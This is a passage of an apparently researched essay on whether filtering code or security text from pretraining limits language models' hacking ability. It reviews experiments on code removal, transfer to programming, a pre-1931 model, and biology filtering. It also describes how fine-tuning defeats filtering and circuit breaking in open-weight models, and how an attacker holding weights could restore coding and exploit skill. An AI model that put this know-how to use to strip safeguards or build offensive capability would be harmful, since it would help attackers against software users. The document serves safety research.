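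The skill argument predicts this result, but other explanations are possible. K3.1 Pro was trained further from K3, so it probably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Moonshot's filter may also have missed material. And the removal did double the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The comparison only approximates excluding just security material from the start of training. If a model trained without security material at any stage programmed as well as an unfiltered twin but still failed most exploit tasks, that would be strong evidence against the skill argument.

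If hacking ability grows out of programming ability, security-only exclusion and task exclusion fail in all three cases, because the model can already hack well before anyone supplies documents or retrains it. This objection doesn't apply to full code exclusion, and it is a reason to prefer full code exclusion, provided that a model trained without code can't learn to program some other way.

### Delay and combined safeguards

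Supporters can accept much of this and still want exclusion to delay the spread of offensive capability, which is how Moonshot defends its filtering. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier adds that Moonshot ranks K3.1 Pro behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The company wants the capability to spread gradually, and argues that open models also help defenders, for instance by checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

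Excluding code may delay attackers only briefly. The Decoder cites a British government estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Irregular describes a similar pace on CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero. Closed models began solving tasks in early 2026, and the open model K3, released in July, has now solved some too. A few extra months would let defenders fix more known flaws, but the filter delays attackers only if no other developer releases an equally capable model without it.

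Safeguards can also support one another, at least while the developer runs the model and can add refusals and monitoring. The results are worse with open weights. O'Brien's team combined filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal processing is disrupted when a forbidden subject comes up. This helped when attackers gave the model documents on the subject, but none of the defences the team tested withstood an attacker who also fine-tuned the model. O'Brien now thinks a robust safeguard would have to stop an open-weight model both from learning the forbidden subject and from reasoning about it in a prompt. He expects that to require new science, since scaling up the known techniques does not look sufficient.

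## What a model loses without code

If hacking skill develops from ordinary programming skill, only the version of the proposal that excludes all code would remove its source. That version would also remove more useful ability than any other. The model would certainly no longer program well. Whether it would also get worse at reasoning, mathematics or everyday questions is less clear, and researchers have published conflicting results since 2023.

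### The loss of programming

The share of code in training data roughly indicates how much the companies that sell models value programming ability, because every token of code takes the place of something else. *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) notes that code made up 4.5% of the pretraining data for Meta's Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual share at 10 to 30%. Beam's share was 35%.

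Zhao and colleagues also ran the closest published experiment to full code exclusion on a corpus of modern size. They sorted about 10 trillion tokens into seven kinds of data, including web pages, books, mathematics and code, and trained some models on all seven kinds and others on everything except the code. Each model saw the same number of tokens, because the researchers took more of the other data to fill the gap. These are the scores for the models with 5 billion parameters:

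| Test | Trained with code | Trained without code |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, average | 35.4 | 23.1 |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 48.8 | 25.0 |
| Mathematics, average | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 15.6 | 12.9 |
| School science questions | 66.6 | 69.9 |
| Professional and academic knowledge | 46.6 | 48.5 |
| Common sense | 68.9 | 69.5 |

The programming average fell by about a third. In the models with 1 billion parameters it fell by half.

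The model trained without code could still write a quarter of the Python functions because Zhao and colleagues removed only standalone code, mostly files from GitHub. They kept documents that mix code with explanation, such as a worked finance problem that includes a short program. Full code exclusion would remove those documents too, so it would probably cause a larger drop than the table shows.

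Aryabumi and colleagues came closer to full exclusion with a much smaller model of 470 million parameters. They removed GitHub and Stack Exchange, the family of sites that includes Stack Overflow, from its training text, and the model scored zero on their programming tests.

Tests of short functions also understate what customers would lose, because many customers now give models tasks that take hours, and small losses at each step add up. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes will finish about 61% of 50-step tasks. At 98% per step, it will finish about 36%. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the decline would be gentler, but a model that has lost half its score on short functions has probably lost much more than one percentage point per step.

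### Does code teach reasoning?

The belief that code improves a model's reasoning began as a guess. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) traces one version of it to Fu and Khot, who speculated in 2022 that code was partly responsible for the better reasoning of OpenAI's later GPT-3 models. The guess was plausible because a program spells out its steps in order, with little ambiguity. But the later models differed from the earlier ones in many other ways, and outsiders could not tell which difference had improved their reasoning.

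*At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on 100 gigabytes of text and 50 gigabytes of Python with an existing model of the same size trained only on text. The model trained with code scored higher on all four tests unrelated to programming, by 4.5 points on logic, 3.9 on analogies, 1.7 on law and 0.1 on science.

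These gains are weak evidence. The logic scores are all consistent with a test of only 22 questions, where one extra correct answer would add 4.5 points. Petty and colleagues point out the more basic problem that the model with code trained on about 42 billion tokens and the text-only model on about 26.5 billion. More data of almost any kind tends to improve a model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of code from that of extra training.

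To keep the amount of data constant, Aryabumi and colleagues trained six 470-million-parameter models on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from none to all. Compared with the model trained without code, the one trained on 25% code did 3.4% better on natural-language reasoning and 3.4% worse on factual knowledge. At 75% code, reasoning held up but knowledge was 31% worse. The model trained only on code did 18.3% worse on reasoning and 86% worse on knowledge.

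All these changes are relative, so if the model without code scores 50 on a test, a 3.4% improvement raises the score to 51.7. On these figures, removing code from an ordinary training run would make the model slightly worse at reasoning and improve its factual knowledge by about as much.

The paper's best-known figure, an 8.2% gain in reasoning, comes from a different recipe. The model first trained on half code and half text, then continued on text with 10% code mixed in. A model that trained on half code throughout gained just 3.2%. In a short final stage on high-quality data, reasoning improved by 3.6% when 20% of the data was code and didn't improve when none was. So a developer who uses code at the right stages of training would lose more by removing it than the simple mixtures suggest, though still not much.

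### Replacing text or adding to it

How much a model loses without code also depends on what, if anything, the developer replaces it with. Petty and colleagues studied this in models with 374 million parameters. They mixed code with text in two ways and trained five copies of the model on each mixture, each from a different random starting point.

In what they call the competitive setting, the total stays at 132 billion tokens and code replaces text. With 25% code, the model sees 33 billion tokens of code and 99 billion of text. In the additive setting, the text stays at 132 billion tokens and the code comes on top. If *m* is the share of code, the total in billions of tokens is

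132 / (1 − *m*)

With 25% code that makes 176 billion tokens, 44 billion of them code.

The distinction matters because code can appear to hurt a model's performance merely by displacing text. The model that Aryabumi and colleagues trained on 75% code was trained on only 50 billion tokens of text, compared with 200 billion for the model without code, so it unsurprisingly recalled fewer facts. In the additive setting, every model is trained on the same amount of text, so missing text can't explain a loss.

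Code improved performance on some tasks in both settings. It helped models turn English sentences into logical formulas, including sentences with a familiar phrase in an unfamiliar position. On the version of this task where code helped most, the fitted trend shows accuracy rising by about 15 points in the competitive setting and 17 in the additive one as the share of code rises from 0 to 100%. Code also helped with arithmetic, especially on longer numbers, although in the competitive setting the benefit peaked when code was 40 to 50% of the data.

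In both settings, models trained on more code did worse at other tasks: putting sentences into the passive, working out what a speaker was implying, and recalling simple facts such as how many legs a horse has. Since this happened even when the models had lost no text, code crowding out text can't be the whole explanation. Petty and colleagues suspect that a model is less likely to learn linguistic patterns when language makes up a smaller proportion of its data.

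Training on code increased the spread of results across a broad collection of non-programming tasks. It clearly raised scores on the tasks it helped most, but in the analysis the paper reports in detail, the change in the average was too small to distinguish from chance.

Either comparison could apply to a developer who removes code. If the budget pays for a fixed number of tokens, more text replaces the code, and the competitive results apply. That text could be hard to find. Without its code, Beam would have had about 15.5 trillion pretraining tokens, and Reflection AI would have needed over half as much again to return to 23.8 trillion. If it had scaled up all the remaining data evenly, it would have trained on its English web pages about 2.3 times on average instead of 1.5. If it had no more text worth using, it could have trained on fewer tokens, which is closer to the additive comparison.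 The model would then have lost whatever the code contributed, but pretraining would have cost about a third less.

The models "without code" were still trained on some code, because their text came from C4, which drops pages containing curly brackets but keeps code written without them. If even a little code helps a model, the comparison underestimates how much a model would lose if all code were removed.

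### Newer and larger experiments

Results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that removing code from training data does little harm to a model's performance outside programming. In the models with 1 and 5 billion parameters, every average score outside programming was higher without code. Their main experiment used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few specialised parts of the network. The version trained with code scored 14.4% lower on mathematics than the version trained without it.

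The paper concludes that code competes with mathematics, most of all with difficult mathematics. The evidence on difficult mathematics is mixed. In the main experiment, the model with code did 47% worse on OlympiadBench, but in all four of the other pairs of models reported in the appendix, the model with code did better on that test. The averages are more consistent and show no general loss of mathematical ability from removing standalone code.

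That appears to contradict Aryabumi and colleagues, who found that some code helps reasoning. Zhao and colleagues think the two results are compatible, because the earlier study counted as code a lot of material that isn't programs, such as HTML and Markdown. They suspect that the benefit comes from documents that combine code, calculation and explanation, which they kept in the training data for all their models. Excluding all code would remove many of these documents, and possibly the reasoning benefit with them, so the experiment doesn't show that full exclusion would do little harm to the model.

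In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined which properties of code help. They fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 120,000 examples of instructions and answers, using code, ordinary language or an equal mix. Training on code or the mix gave the best result on 64% of the language tasks. They then rewrote the code in various ways and repeated the training, for 3,331 runs in all.

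Changes to the code's structure, such as removing all spaces and line breaks, generally did more harm than changes to its meaning, such as shuffling the comments. For tasks other than writing code, pseudocode (an outline of a program in semi-formal English) and flowcharts often worked as well as real code, while numbered steps in plain English generally did worst. An explicit layout of steps and conditions may therefore be what helps, even if it isn't a runnable program.

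This would be encouraging for a developer who wanted to keep the reasoning and drop the code, but all the models in the study had already finished pretraining, almost certainly with plenty of code. The experiment therefore can't show how well pseudocode would work for a model that had never trained on code. Pseudocode is also text about programming, so keeping it would leave the model with a large part of what it needs to learn to program.

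Zhao and colleagues tested a substitute further from programming. They trained a small classifier to recognise the structure of code, and when they ran it on their mathematics data, it picked out long, carefully laid-out derivations. They replaced some of the ordinary mathematics with these derivations without increasing the total. The average mathematics score rose by 17.6%, and programming scores fell by only about 1%. Structured mathematics may supply much of the reasoning benefit that people attribute to code, but this doesn't establish whether it would also teach a model to program.

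*The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest list of abilities that get worse with more code. The researchers trained models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures containing 25, 35 or 45% code. In the larger models, scores on everyday physical reasoning, including a test of how to do practical things with ordinary objects, fell as the share of code rose. Scores on social reasoning tended to rise. The researchers suggest that physical reasoning got worse because code contains few descriptions of the physical world, but their evidence for this cause is weaker than their evidence for the decline.

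A simpler possible explanation is that the models got worse at physical reasoning because they were trained on less text about it. As the share of code rose from 25% to 45%, the share of web text fell from 65% to 25%. The share of reference material, such as Wikipedia and scientific papers, rose from 10% to 30%, which could account for an improvement in science seen in the larger model after fine-tuning. None of the mixtures left code out entirely, so the study doesn't show what the first 25% contributes.

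### Work that runs on code

Nearly all of these experiments measured how well small models answer short questions. None used a model anywhere near the size of Kimi K3, and none put a model trained without code through the long stage of training on agentic tasks that developers now rely on. The largest unmeasured loss could appear at that stage, because an agent acts mostly by writing commands and calling other programs.

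*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) gives some idea of what a model gains from practice on coding tasks. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an earlier Moonshot model, on 1,700 coding tasks written by experts. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. On a set of software projects that take several hours each, longer than anything in its training, it went from finishing 1 of 20 to finishing 5.

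The researchers compared the model's work before and after training and concluded that it had learned to carry a job through to the end, but had learned little new about the subjects involved. If that habit extends to other kinds of work, a developer who excluded code would lose a productive way of teaching it. But the six benchmarks mostly resemble the training tasks in form, so the study doesn't show that practice on code makes a model better at different tasks, such as planning a conference.

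*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) found much less transfer in a narrower skill, choosing the best of several proposed answers. Training small models to do this with programming answers produced only marginal and unstable gains in choosing between mathematical answers.

*Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) offers more direct evidence about agents by comparing two small Spanish-language models that Santillana built as security assistants. These assistants look things up and run commands by writing tool calls, which are short structured messages that another program can carry out. The smaller model, whose pretraining data was about 65% code and technical text, wrote correct tool calls in all six examples he tried. The larger model trained mainly on web pages, then on about 6 billion tokens of data that included practice with tools. It wrote no correct calls at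 any stage of training he tested.

The comparison is only suggestive, because the two models differed in size and training schedule as well as in code, and Santillana describes it as a natural experiment. About three hours of further training on one rented processor taught the larger model to write tool calls, and it then did better than the smaller one on requests involving names and details it had not seen before. A lack of code may leave a model without the habit of giving structured commands, but developers can teach that habit with little further training. Knowing which command to give is a larger part of an agent's job, and no experiment has measured how much of that knowledge depends on code.

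### The cost to defenders

Someone has to find a flaw before anyone can fix it, so a model that can't find flaws is no help to people who repair software. In the photo-sharing example, the programmer and the attacker did almost the same work until the last step, and a model trained without any code could do none of that work for either of them.

Removing only security material would hurt defenders less than removing all code, because the model could still trace a crash and add the missing check. But it would be worse at recognising which crashes an attacker could use. A large project may have thousands of open bug reports, most of them about harmless bugs, and its maintainers need to find the dangerous ones. That judgement depends on knowing how attackers have used similar faults before, and the filter removes that material. The model would also be less useful for checking whether a newly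 announced vulnerability affects a company's systems, or for interpreting the traces an intruder has left.

The two kinds of exclusion differ just as much in their other costs.

| What the developer gives up | Full code exclusion | Security-only exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | About a third, in Beam's case | Probably well under 1% |
| Ordinary programming | Most of it | Little, though the model may write less secure code |
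| Reasoning and mathematics | Probably a small change, but nobody has tested complete removal in a large model | Probably nothing noticeable |
| Work as an agent | Potentially a lot | Probably little |
| Help for defenders | Nearly all technical help with software | Help in judging, testing and investigating attacks |

The estimate for security data comes from the RedSage collection, which is about 0.2% the size of Beam's pretraining data. Removing so little text should hardly affect a model's general abilities, but no one has published a direct comparison.

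Defenders could use a specialised model instead, as ShayBenMoshe suggested. A bank or a security firm could probably afford one and pass whatever checks its developer required. The volunteers who maintain much of the open-source software would find that harder, and other people's systems depend on their work. If attackers can download a comparable unfiltered model, removing code may hinder the defenders who use the filtered one more than it hinders the attackers.

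A developer could reduce this loss by aiming the filter mainly at exploit writing. To repair the photo program, its maintainers need a picture that reliably makes it crash, but they don't need one that takes over the computer. Claude Opus 5 has roughly this balance of abilities, since it trails Anthropic's best model mainly at exploitation. Defenders would still lose something, because they sometimes need a working exploit to convince a busy maintainer that a flaw is serious, and professional testers use exploits to check whether a defence holds.

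## Can a model that never studied code learn to program?

Excluding all code is a large sacrifice for a developer, and it achieves little if the model can learn to program soon afterwards. Whether the model can do so depends partly on transfer, meaning skill in one domain gained from training on another. If ordinary text already teaches a model most of what programming requires, a small amount of Python could teach it the rest and undo the exclusion.

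### From GPT-3 to Codex

GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, learned mostly from web pages and books. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) noted that it could still write simple programs from a short description, but it solved none of the problems in HumanEval, the test the paper introduced to measure that ability. HumanEval consists of 164 small Python problems. Each gives the model the start of a function and an English description of what it should do, such as adding up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. The model writes the rest, and a computer runs the result against several tests.

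The researchers then further trained GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, for 100 billion tokens. The largest of these models, called Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. GPT-J, a model half that size from another group, solved about 11% after training on general data that was 8% GitHub code.

The web pages used to train GPT-3 probably contained some code, so its score of zero suggests that scattered code did not teach a 2020 model to write working functions. But the amount of code left in the training data matters a great deal. When Zhao and colleagues removed only standalone code, their model solved a quarter of the same problems.

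OpenAI started Codex from models trained on text, expecting their knowledge of English to help with programming problems written in English. To the researchers' surprise, these models learned faster but ended up no better than models trained from scratch. Chen, Tworek and colleagues suspect that the Python dataset was so large that the earlier training no longer affected the final result.

This result is somewhat encouraging for supporters of full code exclusion, since text apparently taught the models little about programming that the code didn't teach anyway. But it is just as encouraging for someone trying to undo the exclusion, because a model trained first on text alone and later on code was no worse at programming for having started without code.

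### What text is worth in code

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues had measured the advantage of text training more closely a few months earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021). They trained some models only on Python, and others first on ordinary text from a collection of 24 billion characters and then on the same Python. They then measured each model's loss on Python it had not seen. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

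They expressed the benefit of text as "effective data transferred". Suppose a text-trained model fine-tunes on 1 million characters of Python and reaches a certain loss, and a model of the same size with no text training needs 251 million characters to reach the same loss. The text was then worth the other 250 million characters. When Python is scarce, the quantity follows a simple formula:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

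D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the amount of Python used in fine-tuning, both in characters. N is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. For transfer from text to Python, the researchers found k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a model with 100 million parameters and 1 million characters of Python, which is perhaps 25,000 lines, the formula gives

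19,000 × 1,000,000^0.18 × 100,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 12.0 × 1,096 ≈ 250 million characters.

The same calculation for a model ten times the size, and for ten times as much Python, gives these values of D_T:

| Python used in fine-tuning | 100 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million characters | 250 million characters | 600 million characters |
| 10 million characters | 380 million characters | 910 million characters |

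A model ten times larger benefits about 2.4 times as much from its text training. By this measure, code exclusion becomes easier to undo as models grow, because a larger text-only model learns more from the same small set of programs. Rathi and Radford found medical filtering more effective in larger models, but they compared filtered models with unfiltered ones of the same size, which also improved as they grew.

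Adding Python has a smaller effect on the transfer, since ten times as much raises it by only about half. For a model with 100 million parameters, the text is worth 250 times as much as 1 million characters of Python but only 38 times as much as 10 million. What the model learned from text therefore matters a lot to someone with very little code but hardly at all once they have a great deal, which fits what happened with Codex.

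Anyone trying to restore programming ability is likely to have a great deal of code to train on. Exploits are much scarcer than ordinary programs, so a formula for scarce data might be more useful for them. But Hernandez and colleagues measured transfer only to Python, and the constants for transfer from ordinary code to exploits could be very different.

The researchers also used the formula to estimate how much Python data a GPT-3-sized model's pretraining would be equivalent to before any fine-tuning. The result was 370 million characters, while Codex's training files held over 400 times as much. They acknowledge that the estimate is speculative, because it extends the formula to models about a hundred times larger than theirs and to almost no fine-tuning data. Still, it makes GPT-3's zero on HumanEval less surprising, since a model can predict Python much better than chance and still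 be unable to write a working function.

Most of the benefit of training on text must have come from something other than stray Python in that text. The larger text-only models behaved as if Python had made up about 0.3% of their text. If it really had, adding another 0.3% should have doubled the effective data. When Hernandez and colleagues added that much Python, the effective data rose 4.5-fold. They did not run the same check for other programming languages.

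That check also points to a problem for imperfect filters, because a little leaked code in the target language seems to help about as much as a large amount in other languages. Making half the pretraining data code in other languages, such as C and Java, raised the estimate for a GPT-3-sized model about elevenfold. Only 0.3% of Python had raised the effective data 4.5-fold in the researchers' own models. The two figures come from different calculations, so the comparison is rough.

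Training on text first can make a model worse at programming. When Python was plentiful, the smallest models did worse if they had first been trained on text, and even 10 to 100 times as much Python as they should have needed did not make up the difference. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification. If it occurred in large models, excluding code would impair programming ability in a way that fine-tuning could not repair. But they had not looked for training settings that might prevent it, and they thought large models might behave differently. The Codex experiments reported no such penalty.

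Hernandez and colleagues did not vary the amount of text, so they could not tell whether unlimited text would eventually make code unnecessary. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) offers a way of measuring this:

L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

Here L is the loss on the target domain, p is the amount of pretraining data, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is the loss that no amount of training removes. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to each pair of domains, so α and β differ from the values above. As p grows, A × p^−α shrinks towards zero, but the "transfer gap" G stays, and only fine-tuning data reduces its effect. If the gap between prose and programs is large, a developer could train a code-free model on more and more books without producing a good programmer. The exclusion would still fail once somebody fine-tuned the model on programs.

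### A model from before computers

The cleanest way to keep code out of a model's training is to use text written before there were computers. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin", with the same design and amount of computation, on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages that includes some code.

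They gave HumanEval to such pairs of different sizes. Each prompt included some randomly chosen Python functions, since a model with no knowledge later than 1930 would otherwise have no examples of Python. A model got credit for a problem if any of 100 attempts passed the tests. This scoring is generous, since a model that succeeds on average once in 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting credit.

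The models trained on old text improved slowly and steadily with scale but did far worse than their twins. Levine and colleagues' chart of the results only goes up to 25%, so the twins did poorly too. Codex solved 70.2% of problems when given 100 attempts at each.

The old-text models' correct answers were all one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt. In the most striking case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places forward in the alphabet, going back to "a" after "z". The model had to write the function that decodes it. Talkie copied the encoding function and correctly changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

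Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but a model that tends to copy the nearest example with a small change could also produce the minus sign by luck in 100 attempts. The failed attempts would help settle the question, because luck would be a poor explanation if talkie swapped the sign much more often than it made other one-character changes.

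The comparison between the twins has other weaknesses as a test of code exclusion:

- Some later text got into talkie's training data. The model knows about the United Nations and the division of Germany, so it may also have seen something about computers.
- Old books have to go through text recognition, which makes mistakes. In a controlled test, models trained on raw machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human ones for the same computation, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%.
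- The two collections cover different subjects, a difference that the developers warn about in their code repository, talkie-lm.
- According to the model's page on Hugging Face, *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, talkie can take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. That leaves room for a few short functions but not for a Python manual.

Talkie is also a weak model by current standards. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside their own historical model in *A Language Model from 1913*. Talkie scored 55.8% on easy school science questions, compared with 50.8% for GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, and 77.4% for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Some of the gap with Qwen3-4B reflects the limits of what people knew in 1930, but talkie was also only slightly better than GPT-2 XL at choosing a sensible continuation for a passage.

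So talkie's failure to do more than alter examples is weak evidence about what a frontier model trained without code could do. Such a model might read an entire programming manual in its prompt, write a program, run it and learn from the error messages. Levine and colleagues estimate that over a trillion tokens of historical text are available, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Testing that model would give better evidence, though it would still be much less capable than current models.

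### Teaching talkie to repair software

A person without the weights can do no more than put examples in a prompt, but someone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm describes fine-tuning talkie and its twin on 100,000 records of software agents at work, with the commands the agents typed, the output they got back and the changes they made to the code.

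Both then attempted tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model must fix a reported fault in a real software project. Talkie solved an average of 20 out of 446 tasks (4.5%) over five runs. The twin solved just under 26 (5.8%). Talkie's total ranged from 16 to 23 across runs, so the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

This result is more worrying for exclusion than the HumanEval scores. The twins were far apart on HumanEval, but after fine-tuning on an amount of data that a single developer could handle, there was very little gap between them on a harder kind of task. It apparently made little difference whether a model had been pretrained on the modern web or on Edwardian newspapers. But FineWeb is not a code collection, so the experiment can't show how far talkie would trail a twin that had trained on as much code as Beam.

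Newer models with fuller pretraining do much better after similar practice. Olmedo (2025), in *mini-coder*, fine-tuned two small Qwen 3 models on 400,000 records.

| Model | Parameters | Records used in fine-tuning | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 100,000 | 4.5% |
| talkie's modern twin | 13 billion | 100,000 | 5.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 4 billion | none | 4.0% |
| Qwen 3, fine-tuned | 1.7 billion | 400,000 | 18.6% |
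| Qwen 3, fine-tuned | 4 billion | 400,000 | 26.8% |

Fine-tuning therefore brought a model with no experience of computers to about the level of a modern small model without fine-tuning. Once fine-tuned, the modern models scored much higher, but they also had four times as many records. Better text, more text and more code in pretraining could also have helped, and Olmedo's figures don't separate these causes. The recent large models in Reflection AI's comparison scored between 70.7% and 81.6%.

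Chai (2026), in *SWE-PreTrain*, skipped general pretraining and trained small models from scratch on about 1.76 million records of coding agents' sessions, roughly 63 billion tokens. He tested them on 91 of the easier SWE-bench Verified tasks. The largest model, with 905 million parameters, solved 34, and one with 22.8 million solved 3.

One of the bugs the tiny model fixed was in xarray, a Python library for scientific data. When a user merged two datasets, the library could return the first dataset's own attributes instead of a copy, so a change to the merged data also altered the original. The model fixed this in 25 steps. The bug report made the job easier by suggesting that the library return a copy, but the model still had to find the right place in a real project and change it. The training data contained none of the test problems' descriptions or reference fixes.

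Chai's results, like the Codex experiments, indicate that a model can learn to program without first training on a wide range of text. They also suggest that someone could teach a code-free model using records from coding agents. The small models learned from such records, including some from Anthropic's Claude Code, so they were imitating systems that were already competent. These records exist because other developers kept code in their training data. As long as those developers continue to do so, one company can't make the records scarce by leaving code out of its own data.

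### From short functions to exploits

Solving HumanEval problems is far easier than breaking into a computer. Chen, Tworek and colleagues compare some of the problems to simple job interview questions. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) reports that a system built on GPT-4 solved 94.4% of HumanEval. Two years later, no publicly evaluated model could solve any of Irregular's long hacking tasks.

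Finding and exploiting the flaw behind the photo-sharing program's crash is harder than writing the function that contains it. That function, which calculates how much memory a picture needs, would be simple enough for HumanEval, but its description wouldn't mention that the result can overflow. Turning the flaw into an exploit takes several more steps, each of which depends on the one before.

Codex was particularly bad at tasks with several dependent steps, even though it had trained on 159 gigabytes of Python. The largest model succeeded in 90% of its attempts at adding one to every number in a list, but only 17% at adding up the odd numbers at even positions. It succeeded in 0.5% of its attempts at decoding a cipher that splits a message into groups of three letters and rotates each group. Like talkie's cipher task, this one requires an inverse function, but swapping a plus for a minus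 does not solve it.

Repairing real software is a closer proxy for hacking, because it includes exploring an unfamiliar project and running commands to see what happens. But in a repair task, somebody has already noticed the fault and described it. An attacker looking for a new vulnerability has no such report, and also has to control what the program does when it fails. The fine-tuned talkie repairs only one in twenty faults, so it would be of little use for this, though it might help with writing small scripts or modifying existing exploits.

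Even so, an unreliable model can be useful to an attacker who has a copy of the target software, because he can run a hundred attempts and keep the one that works. Codex solved 28.8% of programming problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% with a hundred. The same approach is much riskier against a live system, since each failed attempt may crash the program or alert its owner.

If an attacker could only send prompts, removing all code from the training data would probably have kept models of talkie's generation from helping with exploits. It looks like a much weaker defense against someone who holds the weights, because the data needed to teach programming is public and an early lack of code seems to do little lasting harm to a model's ability to learn it. The experiments don't show how much training a large code-free model would need to match current coding models. An attacker would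 have to pay for that training before starting on exploits, and could avoid the expense by downloading a model that already programs.

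## Filtering biology and medicine out of language models

The strongest evidence for excluding training data comes from biology and medicine, where researchers trained matching models from scratch, with and without text on a subject, and compared the results. Nobody has published such a comparison for hacking. How much this evidence supports filtering out code or security text depends on how closely hacking resembles those subjects.

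### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic needed a filter that used little enough compute to run over an entire pretraining corpus. They had no labelled documents to test it on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. Some of these answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and the rest answered questions about weapons. Sonnet was also the best at telling the two kinds apart, but running it on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model that did almost as well.

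Chen and colleagues also tried combining the two classifiers. Models trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data, though the filter was meant to make them do worse. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the documents Sonnet had written. A developer filtering security text could run into the same problem, and might not discover it without training a model on the filtered data.

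For the main experiment, Anthropic pretrained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, one model with the filter and one without. It tested both on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public benchmark of knowledge related to weapons. For "medium" models, whose size Anthropic doesn't specify, filtering lowered the score from 33.7% to 30.8%.

That is a fall of 2.9 percentage points, yet Anthropic describes it as a 33% reduction. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25% by guessing. Only the part of the score above 25% reflects knowledge, and the share of that part left after filtering is

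(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Filtering therefore removed about a third of it.

Allowing for guesses is reasonable, but the 33% reduction doesn't show how little the unfiltered model knew. A model that guesses when it doesn't know the answer needs to know about 12% of the answers to score 33.7%, and about 8% to score 30.8%. If each score is off by its stated margin of 0.4 points, the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%.

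The filter caused no significant drop in general knowledge, ordinary science, mathematics, prose or code at the threshold Anthropic chose. Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning on the filtered-out material to future work, so their experiment gives no evidence about an attacker who can retrain the model.

### Measuring what a filtered model knows

*Deep Ignorance* tested filtering on models that knew more. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, enough for the unfiltered model to answer about half of WMDP's biology questions correctly. The "strong" filter used only the blocklist, removing every document that contained two or more of its 6,178 terms. The "weak" filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion it kept flagged documents that the classifier cleared.

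The blocklist was deliberately crude. It caught 98% of the target documents in the team's test sets, but over half of what it flagged in the more varied set was harmless. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Another version removed flagged documents only if the classifier rated them more likely than not to be on the target subject. That version removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth as many.

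Measuring the effect was harder than the team expected, because models can score well on WMDP without any knowledge of biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three other models, given only the answer options and not the questions, scored between 50% and 55%. The team dropped the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly and kept the other 868. They also ran a version that hides the options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, so the model can't compare the options and eliminate implausible ones.

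| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Target biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General and academic knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

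Random guessing scores 25% on both biology tests. By Anthropic's formula, the strong filter removed 42% of the model's knowledge as measured with visible answer options, and all of it as measured with hidden options. The weak filter removed 50% and 84%, respectively. The team trusts the hidden-option test more because it is harder to answer using tricks, but some of what the visible-option test measures may be real partial knowledge.

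A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed exam questions along with the biology, leaving the model unfamiliar with the format. To check this, the team fine-tuned an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 exam questions, after removing any that contained blocked terms. Both models gained about two points on the target biology, so unfamiliarity with exams doesn't explain the gap between them.

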